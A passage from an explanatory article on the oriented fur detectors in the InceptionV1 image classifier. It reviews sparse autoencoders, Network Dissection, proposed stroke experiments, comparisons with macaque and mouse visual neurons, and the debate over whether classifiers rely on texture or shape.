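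On images of simple shapes, learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the activity of three networks after rotation and reflection. For networks trained on galaxies and blood cells, the figures were about 95% and 89%, though assuming that the activity stayed the same gave about 92% and 81%. Erdogan and Lucic trained small classifiers on the new autoencoders' features to predict image properties, and these did better than classifiers trained on features from ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders. But the new autoencoders often reproduced the layer's activity less accurately, so accurate reconstruction is not a reliable sign of useful features.

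The experiments used only quarter turns and reflections, which would be too coarse to account fully for fur. One feature could cover partings at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but a parting at 45 degrees would need another feature.

### Many detectors or one continuous feature

The separate units may not be the right things to count. A more recent paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. Only a few blocks are active at once, but activity can vary freely within an active block. The block's overall strength shows that a feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the feature it is.

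When Fel and colleagues applied this method to InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every angle. The original units cover the angles coarsely, with gaps, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps by adding a separate feature for each narrow range. Fel and colleagues argue that these units and features are all fragments of one continuous feature. They rotated drawn curves through a full circle and split the block's response into harmonics. Those repeating once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

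This is compatible with a family of separate detectors. Ten identical, evenly spaced units whose responses fall off smoothly with angle would also produce a closed loop made of such waves, and the rate of falloff would determine the proportions of the waves. The block describes the family more briefly, but the weights in the next layer still apply to the individual units.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes units that repeat after 180 degrees as reading off the second wave. Line detectors also repeat for the simpler reason that a line looks the same after half a turn. Any response that repeats after 180 degrees contains only waves that repeat an even number of times per turn, because a half turn reverses the sign of all the others.

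The same rule suggests an experiment on fur. If a block of mixed3b responded to fur, one could rotate a drawn V-shaped parting through a full circle and look for waves in the block's response that repeat an odd number of times. A block sensitive only to the angles of the strokes would produce none, because a V and an upside-down V contain the same angles. Clear odd waves would mean that the block was also sensitive to which strokes lie on which side.

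## How well the fur reading has been tested

Nobody appears to have tested how the fur detectors respond to a rotated parting, or to have published a study devoted to them since the 2020 survey. The long series of tests done on the curve detectors in the same layer provides a standard of comparison.

### Seven kinds of evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors of mixed3b really detect curves, and they recommend the same list for checking other units:

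1. **Feature visualisation.** Images optimised to activate the units reliably show curves.
2. **Dataset examples.** Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. **Synthetic stimuli.** The units respond to drawn curves near their preferred angle, on various backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
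4. **Joint tuning.** As a photograph that activates one unit rotates, that unit's response fades and its neighbour's rises.
5. **Implementation.** The weights from the layer below spell out a procedure for detecting curves.
6. **Downstream use.** Units in the next layer use the curve detectors to find circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. **Handwritten circuits.** Artificial units with weights set by hand behave much like the originals.

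The most detailed work on photographs concerned one curve detector, unit 379. Nick Cammarata sampled photographs evenly from different levels of activation. Without seeing the activations, he sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with clear curves producing the highest levels. But the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity.

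The other 45% is a less serious gap than it looks, because many of the photographs that Cammarata had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. The team found these through attribution, which multiplies the activity of each mixed3a unit by its weight to unit 379 to show which inputs made the unit respond. Attribution also helps prevent false associations, such as mistaking unit 379 for a clock detector because many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks.

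Drawn curves raised the activation of curve detectors by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations. The detectors also had an unexpected preference for short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers called combing. They could not explain it, but one suggestion was that it lets the network use curve detectors to find fur.

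Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that any other causes of activation that exist must be rare or have a weaker effect.

### What exists for the fur detectors

| Kind of evidence | State for the oriented fur detectors |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Published in the survey |
| Dataset examples | Used by the survey's researchers, but with no published analysis of strong, moderate and weak responses |
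| Synthetic stimuli | None |
| Joint tuning | None, though the article on equivariance lists the units as rotated copies |
| Implementation | In outline: one diagram and a short description |
| Downstream use | The survey lets readers inspect the weights to the next layer, but does not interpret them for fur |
| Handwritten circuits | None |

Feature visualisation and dataset examples, the two kinds of evidence at the top of the table, are fairly strong together. Olah and colleagues call the combination "already quite a strong argument" in the case of a different unit, a dog-head detector. The curve researchers also report that they understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, and that this first impression held up through months of tests they had expected to take a week.

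This is some reason to trust a quick reading of the fur units, but curves are an unusually favourable case. The researchers chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and check. The high-low frequency detectors, by contrast, confused the researchers at first.

Photographs are also limited as evidence here because they show fur attached to animals. Olah and colleagues warn that detectors for fur texture and for a dog's body could be highly correlated yet differ in important ways. Optimised images help to separate fur from the rest of the dog, but those made for a whole channel can hide how the strokes are arranged. The published evidence that these units respond to fur is therefore stronger than the evidence that they respond to its parting. The circuit diagram supports the claim about parting, and the appearance of similar units in the network with built-in rotated copies supports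 it more weakly.

The way later units use the fur detectors could provide an independent check on the fur reading. *Zoom In* describes a dog-head circuit that combines fur with eyes, snouts and tongues, but does not say whether the fur signal comes from the oriented detectors. If it does, the circuit's weights should favor different parting angles at different positions around the head. A later unit that weighted every fur detector equally at every position would be using them only to find fur, whatever the angle of its parting.

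### Unit 372 and automatic labels

Network Dissection, an automatic method, often gave mixed3b units the names of whole objects, so it is not necessarily a better judge than researchers who already expect to find fur. For example, it matched unit 372, the whisker unit, with cats. Its scoring rule and vocabulary can produce such labels.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected pictures in which people had marked nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method runs a network on all of them and finds the threshold that each unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's map of responses to the size of the picture and marks the region M where the response is above the threshold. It then compares M with the region L that people labelled with a concept:

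```
IoU = total area of (M and L) / total area of (M or L)
```

The ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and his co-authors counted a unit as a detector if its highest ratio for any concept was above 0.04, and named it after that concept.

Suppose a unit responds exactly to the whiskers on the left of every cat, and these take up 5% of the cat's area. Its overlap with the label "cat" is 5% of the cat, and the combined region is the whole cat, so the score is 0.05. The unit would therefore count as a cat detector unless a label for whiskers gave it a higher score. Even a whisker label could not specify the side, because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top". For example, they reduced "left front cat leg" to "cat" and "leg".

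*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Low scores are partly a result of the method. If a concept covers 5% of the pictures' area, a unit that marks only 0.5% of that area cannot score above 0.1, however accurate it is. This makes a score of 0.05 hard to interpret, because the unit could be a good detector of the concept or a detector of something that often accompanies it. The paper also objects that a matching label does not show what role the unit plays in the network. Finding that out would require removing the unit or tracing its connections.

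The texture labels are also limited because none of them names fur or gives an angle. They come from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013), which started with 98 English words that psychologists had compiled. It dropped words such as "corrugated", which describes the shape of a surface, and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled". The remaining 47 include "fibrous", "matted" and "swirly". They were deliberately chosen to describe patterns rather than materials such as fur, so "veined" can apply to a leaf or to marble.

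Cimpoi and colleagues also chose pictures that a single texture almost entirely fills, and each label applies to the whole picture. Adding the word "furry" would therefore not solve the problem. If partings covered 3% of the area of the furry pictures, a unit that marked every parting perfectly would score 0.03 and fail the test, while a unit that responded to fur anywhere would score much higher.

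Angle is also lost in the results that MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau's team worked, posted for the first layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Only 13 of the layer's 96 units pass the threshold, and five of those are labelled "veined". First layers of this kind consist mostly of edge filters at particular angles and colour contrasts, yet the texture labels do not include an angle. For a deeper layer, the same results include a unit labelled "hair", as a part of an object, with a score of 0.04. The method can therefore find hair but cannot record the direction in which it lies.

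Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from their data. They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. For the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 76% to 91% of labels written by people, depending on the layer. The method therefore works worst in the early layers, so if it reported no fur partings in mixed3b, that would be weak evidence that the network doesn't detect them.

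### Other explanations of the fur units

Unit 372 also shows how similar the alternatives can be. Whiskers spread from a small area, as the hairs on either side of a parting do. They differ from fur mainly in being longer, sparser and set against a smoother background. An optimised image might not show whether a unit detects whiskers or fur, because the width and number of the image's strokes are among its least reliable details. Whisker detectors and fur detectors could even share some inputs from mixed3a.

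A unit might also respond to any lines that converge at a suitable angle, whether or not they are fur. The network has a small detector for diverging lines in conv2d2, and a larger version would respond to partings, feathers, palm leaves and the spokes of a wheel. Photographs of dogs could still dominate the strongest examples because ImageNet contains so many of them. The survey's account of the circuit is evidence against this explanation, since the unit's main inputs detect patches of fur rather than single lines. The strength of that evidence depends on how specific those inputs are to fur, and nobody has published tests of them.

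The unit may also be responding to the outline of a furry animal, where hairs stick out at a range of angles and the strokes on the animal often meet other strokes or edges in the background. The network combines these cues in unit 376, the boundary detector that responds more strongly to fur. A parting detector needs fur on both sides, so a response in the middle of an evenly lit coat is better evidence for one than a response at the edge of a dog.

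A unit can also respond to both partings and something unrelated. One unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and its optimised images contain eyes, whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues stress that it is not detecting a subtle feature the two share. Such polysemantic units make circuits much harder to interpret. If one unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

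### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents a feature with a combination of units and so fits in more features than it has units. A layer of n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If two features rarely occur together, sharing units causes little interference. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars.

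Individual units can still be a sensible place to start. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures that preserve all the layer's information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. This result comes from a late layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, so it only indirectly supports reading single units in mixed3b.

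Sparse autoencoders try to recover the features that superposition hides. If x is the list of activities in a layer at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

```
x ≈ b + Σ fi(x) · di
```

where b is a constant list, di is the direction of feature i, and fi(x) is that feature's strength. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. For mixed3b, Gorton first used only the 96 units of the five-by-five branch and allowed eight times as many features, or 768. The training sampled positions with large activations more often, so that the autoencoder did not spend most of its capacity on plain backgrounds.

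Gorton separated the general and fur-specific boundary features in unit 376 this way. An example with invented numbers shows why the unit alone would not reveal them. If the general feature adds 1 to the unit's activity and the fur feature adds 0.5, a boundary between two smooth objects gives 1, and a boundary with fur gives 1.5 if both features are active. The unit then looks like a single boundary detector that responds somewhat more strongly to fur. An oriented fur detector could be a similar sum, with one feature for converging strokes of any kind and another for parted fur.

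The autoencoder's features need checking too. Unit 359 responds to curves at two very different angles, and Gorton's autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Increasing the penalty weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the single-curve features, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact. A parting feature should pass the same test before anyone treats it as real. Gorton also sampled photographs at random from ten levels of activation for each feature, which helps guard against reading too much into the strongest examples.

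Training on one branch relied on each feature staying within that branch. Gorton later trained on the whole layer and found that many features span branches, so the fur-boundary feature behind unit 376 may be only the part of a larger feature that lies in that branch.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* trained its autoencoders on whole layers for this reason. They cover mixed4a to mixed4e and have 16 times as many features as the layer has units, with only the 32 strongest features active at any position. In mixed4b, features concentrated in the five-by-five branch often respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. One path runs from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The study traced this path by switching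 off activity related to one feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer.

Later layers of the network therefore contain features for both fur and the direction an animal faces. But the path starts one layer after mixed4a and two after mixed3b, so it does not connect these features to the oriented fur detectors. The description of the fur feature also mentions colour and fluffiness but not how the hair lies.

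### An experiment with drawn fur

A test with drawn strokes would be the most useful addition to the evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ran a similar test using drawn pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the border and the ratio between the two patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. In a test for fur, the two sides would differ in the angle of their strokes.

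A test could use computer-drawn pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a parting line through the centre of a fur detector's receptive field. The strokes on each side would take one of 12 orientations, 15 degrees apart, giving 144 pairs. The line would also take 12 angles, giving 1,728 combinations. Twelve angles are enough because turning the line by 180 degrees only swaps the two sides. Drawing each combination 20 times with the strokes in different random places would give 34,560 pictures, a small job for a network of this size. Recording the unit's response before the ReLU, as the curve researchers did, would also show inhibition.

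For a vertical parting line, a detector of V-shaped partings should respond most to strokes at 120 degrees on the left and 60 on the right, and much less when the two are swapped. If the unit responds equally strongly to the swapped picture, it registers both angles but not which side they are on. If it responds most to 60 degrees on both sides, it detects fur combed in one direction, and if it responds equally to all pairs of angles, it ignores orientation.

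To tell whether the unit responds to fur or to whiskers, other lines or boundaries, a test has to change the strokes as well as their angles. The table gives the response each explanation predicts when the drawing is at the unit's preferred angle.

| Drawing | Parted fur | Any converging lines | Whiskers | Fur-covered boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of short, fine strokes in a V | strong | strong | weak | weak |
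| Six long, thin, pale strokes in a V-shaped fan | weak | strong | strong | weak |
| Six thick, dark bars in the same fan | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| Short, fine strokes on one side, plain grey on the other | weak | weak | weak | strong |

The number of strokes should vary in several steps from six to several hundred, since the point at which the response rises or falls would show whether the unit responds to whiskers or a coat. The one-sided drawing should appear at several contrasts, because half a parting at high contrast can produce the same response as a whole one at normal contrast, as it does in the toy detector. Widening the transition between the two sides would show whether the unit responds more strongly to a sharp parting or a smooth fan.

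Colour is harder to interpret. A unit that responds equally to brown and bright green strokes detects parted strokes in general, and would also respond to parted grass. But if a unit preferred brown, black and white, that would not prove it detects fur, because many other things have those colours.

Weak responses to every drawing would be ambiguous too, since the unit might depend on shading or fine detail that the drawings lack. Photographs of real fur avoid this problem. If the coat is combed at 60 degrees, reflecting the right half of the photograph onto the left gives 120 degrees on the left and 60 on the right, which is a V. Reflecting the left half onto the right gives an upside-down V of the same kind of hair. The perfect symmetry of these pictures could affect the unit, so some versions should join two different patches of the coat. Repeating the procedure with grass and brushed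 metal would show how much the response depends on fur.

Tests with drawings or altered photographs cannot rule out that the unit also responds to something unrelated that nobody thought to include. Ruling this out requires sampling ordinary photographs at random from every level of the unit's activity and having people sort them without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did for curves.

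## Whether other networks and animal brains have similar detectors

Olah's group suspected that the fur circuit was specific to ImageNet because so many of ImageNet's categories are dogs. If that is right, networks trained on other photographs should lack it. The group also proposed a broader hypothesis, universality, that networks with different designs and tasks form the same features and connect them in the same ways. They called their evidence for it "anecdotal". It consisted mainly of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors that they had seen in several networks, and did not include fur detectors.

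The two ideas are compatible if networks learn the same features from similar photographs. Researchers do not yet know which photographs lead a network to learn fur detectors.

### Training without dogs

The direct test is to retrain InceptionV1 on other photographs and look for the detectors. Nobody appears to have done this for fur, or to have looked for oriented fur detectors in a network trained on scenes.

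Removing only the dogs from ImageNet would not be enough, since cats, foxes and other furry animals would remain. The table shows what three explanations of the detectors predict for different training sets. These predictions are inferences, not published results.

| Training photographs | Detectors depend on dogs | Detectors depend on any fur | Detectors depend on any converging strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
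| ImageNet without dogs | absent | present | present |
| ImageNet without furry animals | absent | absent | present |
| Scenes with grass and foliage | absent | absent | present |
| Man-made objects only | absent | absent | rare or absent |

Dog breeds are unusually hard to tell apart, so the categories that replace them should be about as hard. Otherwise the network might lack fur detectors only because the task no longer required distinguishing fine textures. Each version should also be trained several times from different random weights, because a detector might fail to form in a single run by chance.

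Looking only at single units could miss a fur-parting detector, because a network with no obvious fur unit could still represent partings with a combination of units, as InceptionV1 does for the extra curve detectors that Gorton found.

Matching units between networks by how closely their responses agree could pair a fur detector with a dog-body detector. Olah and his co-authors therefore want researchers to identify the same features in several layers of each network, then show that the weights between them match. For fur, that would mean finding detectors for small patches of fur in one layer and for partings in the next, with the patches arranged the same way in each network. Testing each network on drawings of partings would be a simpler first step.

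### High-low frequency detectors in other networks

There is much better evidence of this kind for high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They lie at similar depths, about 29% of the way through the layers in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% in InceptionV4 and InceptionV1. Each network has a family of these detectors that together cover the full circle of directions.

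The researchers also factorised the weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found the same two groups of inputs as in InceptionV1. Finding similar groups in networks without InceptionV1's narrow layer of intermediate channels makes it less likely that this layer made the groups look cleaner than they were.

The researchers also found three candidate detectors in a copy of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. This is the most relevant result for the question about dogs because the training set is different, but it is also the least developed. The article names the three directions that the candidates detect but reports no tests of them.

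Entezari and Bair (2019) had earlier come across something very similar using a different method. They showed a convolutional network simple blurred shapes from an experiment on the visual system. Many units at every level were selective for blur. One class, which they named blur-contrast boundary units, responded best to oriented or shaped boundaries between regions of high and low blur.

These results make it more plausible that other networks could form parting detectors, because they show that several designs learn to compare textures in different parts of a receptive field. They are weak evidence that other networks do form them. A sharp object in front of a blurred background can appear in a photograph of almost anything. The photographs that most activate one high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 include the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, and brushed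 metal beside a shiny screen. Partings occur only where there is hair or something like it, so a network trained on kitchens and streets would be much more likely to learn high-low frequency detectors than parting detectors.

### Herringbone patterns and monkey neurons

No published study appears to have recorded how an animal's neurons respond to fur partings. The closest experiments use other patterns whose strokes change angle from place to place. Most record from macaque monkeys, in the primary visual cortex (V1) or in two later areas, V2 and V4.

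*Neuronal Responses to Texture-Defined Form in Macaque Visual Area V2* (El-Shamayleh and Movshon, 2011) used herringbone patterns that look much like rows of partings. Each pattern had alternating strips of fine stripes, with the stripes in neighboring strips at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the borders between strips. The borders were therefore alternately V-shaped partings and upside-down ones, although the stripes faded into each other instead of meeting at a sharp line. The borders drifted across the screen while the stripes stayed still.

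The 45-degree angle between the stripes and the borders makes it possible to tell which of the two a neuron responds to. A neuron that prefers vertical and responds only to the stripes should fire when the borders are diagonal, because one set of stripes is then vertical. A neuron that also prefers vertical but responds to the borders should fire when the borders are vertical. El-Shamayleh and Movshon rotated the pattern through 16 directions and recorded from 128 V2 neurons in nine anaesthetised macaques.

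Most of the neurons (77) followed only the stripes. Another 42 followed the stripes but were also affected by how the borders moved or how the stripes were arranged. Only nine followed the angle of the borders, and just one of those preferred the same angle for borders as for ordinary stripes. A smaller set of 26 neurons from V1 gave broadly similar results.

The group of 42 is more relevant to fur than one would guess from the count of nine. A neuron in this group might respond to vertical stripes flanked by horizontal ones when they form a shape like a z, but not an s. Its response, like a parting detector's, depends on where each angle lies, not just on which angles are present.

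The researchers were testing whether V2 might be the last stage of a filter–rectify–filter model, which psychologists use to explain how people tell textures apart. Small filters detect local brightness patterns, rectification makes negative responses positive or discards them, and a larger filter then compares the results across the image. The toy parting detector follows much the same steps.

El-Shamayleh and Movshon's experiment could have missed a neuron that worked like the toy detector. They chose the stripe width and pattern size for each neuron based on its responses to plain gratings, which are stripes at a single angle. The toy detector responds to a parting with hair at 45 degrees but never to strokes at a single angle, so a neuron like it would have given them little response on which to base those choices. The study is good evidence that V2 rarely represents the angle of a texture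 border independently of the strokes around it, but weaker evidence that V2 has no neurons that detect partings.

Neurons also tended to respond more strongly when the pattern had borders. The peak response to herringbones averaged 2.1 times the peak response to a control in which the two sets of stripes alternated in time over the whole patch. This is probably because stripes at a neuron's preferred angle suppress its response when they lie around its receptive field, and the herringbone has fewer of them there. A neuron can therefore respond strongly near a parting without detecting it.

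### Curved patterns and textures in later areas

El-Shamayleh and Movshon concluded that signals for borders between textures are probably clearer in areas after V2, which fits brain-imaging studies of people. *Glass pattern responses in macaque V2 neurons* (Smith, Kohn and Movshon, 2007) is consistent with this. It used patterns of dots whose local pairings create a larger structure, such as a set of rings. V2 neurons responded to the local pairings, much as V1 neurons do, and the larger structure in the surrounding area did not affect their responses.

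Some neurons in macaque visual area V4 are sensitive to how stripes are arranged. *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex* describes tests of 118 V4 cells with straight, polar and hyperbolic gratings. The polar gratings included concentric rings and stripes that spread from a centre like spokes. About 16% of the cells responded significantly more to polar or hyperbolic gratings than to straight ones, while 8% significantly preferred straight ones.

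The spoke pattern has the same orientation field as a whorl of hair, and part of it resembles a smooth fan. This is probably the nearest published parallel to the idea that fur precursors "converge". But gratings are made of regular bars, so a cell that prefers them may be responding to the converging shape rather than to texture. The angle also changes smoothly across the pattern, so the result provides little evidence about sharp partings.

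Other studies have tested whether neurons respond to more than a texture's orientation. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compared responses to synthetic textures and to noise images with matching power spectra. It used recordings from 58 sites in V1, 120 in V2 and 108 in V4, with several neurons recorded together at each site. Natural texture structure often changed the responses in V2 and V4, but not in V1. Whole-image orientation and coherence are unlikely to explain this difference, because the matched noise preserves them. A brain area would need this kind of sensitivity to distinguish fur from streaky noise.

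Mice show a similar progression. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* reports that mice can learn to tell textures from matched noise, and that a secondary visual area called LM is more selective for textures than V1.

Shading may add information about which way a surface faces. Hanazawa and Komatsu found in 2001 that some macaque V4 neurons are tuned to the direction of brightness gradients in textured surfaces, not just their orientation. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, tested V4 neurons with eight solid shapes lit from four directions. The neurons were broadly selective for both shape and lighting, with no single lighting direction favoured. Shading could in principle help to show which way the hairs in a coat grow, but neither study used hair.

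### Two-part receptive fields in mice

The most detailed parallel comes from the primary visual cortex of mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) adapted the varied-image method that Cadena's team had used on VGG-19. The method normally requires access to a network's weights, so they first trained a network to imitate the neurons.

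Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to a new image. After an adjustment for noise in the recordings, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. For each neuron studied, the researchers then generated 20 varied images that the model predicted would produce at least 85% of the response to the best single image. When they tested these images on 500 of the same neurons, the images produced 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

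Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part responded only to a particular pattern in a fixed place, while the other responded to almost any crop of a certain texture. To test this description, Ding and his co-authors made new images for each neuron. Images with texture across the whole field produced 31% of the response to the varied images, while images with a fixed pattern in one part and texture in the other produced 86%.

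Removing the fixed part from the best image reduced the response to 74%, and removing the textured part reduced it to 33%. Substituting another neuron's texture also weakened the response, so these neurons did not respond equally well to all textures.

To find out what the neurons might be used for, the team ran their model on more than a million crops of bird photographs in which people had outlined the bird. For about half the neurons, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in strongly activating crops than in random ones. The researchers then kept the outlines but filled the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and angles. The model predicted that 99.1% of neurons would respond most to a crop containing a boundary:

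| Difference across the preferred boundary | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Fineness of the stripes only | 39.2% |
| Angle of the stripes only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

The two sides of a parting in an even coat differ mainly in stroke angle, so the 21.6% are the closest to parting detectors. These preferences are predictions from a model that had performed well on other images, not recordings of responses to the striped birds. The table also lists only the best crop for each neuron, so it does not show whether a neuron would respond less if the two angles swapped sides.

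Ding and colleagues note that the mouse neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors, since the textured part usually prefers finer detail than the fixed part. Olah's group wrote in 2020 that some neuroscientists considered these detectors a good candidate for a feature found first in artificial networks and later in brains, and that such a discovery would be very strong evidence for universality. Shared training cannot explain the resemblance, because the mice were not trained to label ImageNet.

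However, the match is only partial, because a high-low frequency detector compares two textures, while the mouse neurons need a specific pattern on one side. When Ding's team tried a version of their description with texture in both parts, the resulting images were less like the originals and activated the neurons less. This also counts against treating these neurons as parting detectors, because a parting has texture on both sides. The team's earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems alike. The published paper more cautiously proposes that both kinds of system may share the two-part structure.

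The evidence about wiring is weaker for animal brains than for artificial networks. The researchers used a separate map of connections in one mouse's visual cortex to examine 706 connected pairs of neurons. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its preferred images than the sending neuron did. On their index of variety, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This fits the idea that tolerant neurons are built from less tolerant ones, as complex Gabors are in InceptionV1, but the difference is small and there were only 19 sending neurons.

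Another mouse study is more relevant to strokes at two angles. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used small patches of moving stripes to measure angle preference in separate parts of a neuron's receptive field. They found that some neurons preferred different angles in different parts of the field. A neuron that preferred 120 degrees on the left and 60 on the right would have the basic arrangement of a parting detector, but it would also need to respond more to the two together than to either alone. The researchers contrast these neurons with those in primate V1, whose receptive fields are closer to Gabor filters, so the result may not apply to monkeys or people.

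These studies show that sensitivity to how texture is oriented or arranged is not unique to InceptionV1, but none identifies a neuron for parted fur. Researchers could look for one with the predictive models of mouse neurons. They could run drawings of partings at many angles through the models, pick out any neuron predicted to respond strongly to a V and weakly to an upside-down V, and then show both drawings to the mouse whose neuron was modeled. The strokes would have to be fairly broad because mice do not see fine detail well.

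## What fur detectors suggest about the features used to recognise objects

Classifiers may recognise objects by shape, texture or both, and researchers have argued since 2018 over how much each matters. Oriented fur detectors appear to respond to how a texture is arranged. If later layers use that arrangement, a network could learn something about an animal's shape or pose from its coat.

When Olah and colleagues wrote *Zoom In*, they often encountered the belief that networks understand only texture. They observed that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with an object. One of their main counterexamples to the belief is a circuit for dog heads, which uses fur as one of its inputs.

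### The dog-head circuit

The circuit spans four layers of InceptionV1. For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. The network then forms units that respond to a head facing either way, a pattern that Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

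A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the evidence that the parts of a head have a left-facing arrangement, and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

```
left unit  = max(0, l − r)
right unit = max(0, r − l)
head unit  = left unit + right unit
```

A head facing left gives l = 1 and r = 0, so the head unit responds with 1. A head facing right also gives 1. If the eyes, fur and snout are scrambled so that they fit both arrangements equally well, l and r cancel and the response is 0. A unit that detected the same parts regardless of their arrangement would respond to all three pictures.

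A face seen from the front might also fit both arrangements equally well, so the real circuit probably does not rely on this calculation alone. The essay mentions more direct connections from parts of the head to the later units, which bypass the left and right pathways.

The weights also depend on position. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the two pathways join, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues show in their article on equivariance that the weights from the two kinds of head are mirror images. They also describe mirrored units for a person beside an animal, which human detectors excite on one side and inhibit on the other.

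The researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found this solution, because a jumble detector would have been much simpler. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but the essay doesn't report such a test.

Neither article's text gives a weight from an oriented fur detector to any unit in the dog-head circuit. InceptionV1's weights are public, so someone could trace the connections. For now, the circuit is evidence that the network is sensitive to the arrangement of a head's parts, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction of the fur.

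### Evidence that classifiers rely on texture

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of them for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, in 16 broad categories such as cat, clock and truck. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The researchers made the images with style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout resembles one picture and its Gram matrices match those of another.

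The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 pictures, three per category. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur that filled the picture, while textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly.

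People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 therefore preferred texture by more than two to one, though less strongly than ResNet-50 or VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19.

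Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference depends on the training pictures. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) asked how well a network can classify images using only small patches. They altered ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each patch for every category, and the network, called a BagNet, averages the scores regardless of where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge point out that in such a model, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence for a bicycle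 than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet using 17-pixel patches had the correct category among its five best guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in the cue-conflict study. A BagNet is close to the jumble detector that Olah's group had imagined. Its accuracy makes the separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads more surprising, because ImageNet can largely be solved without them.

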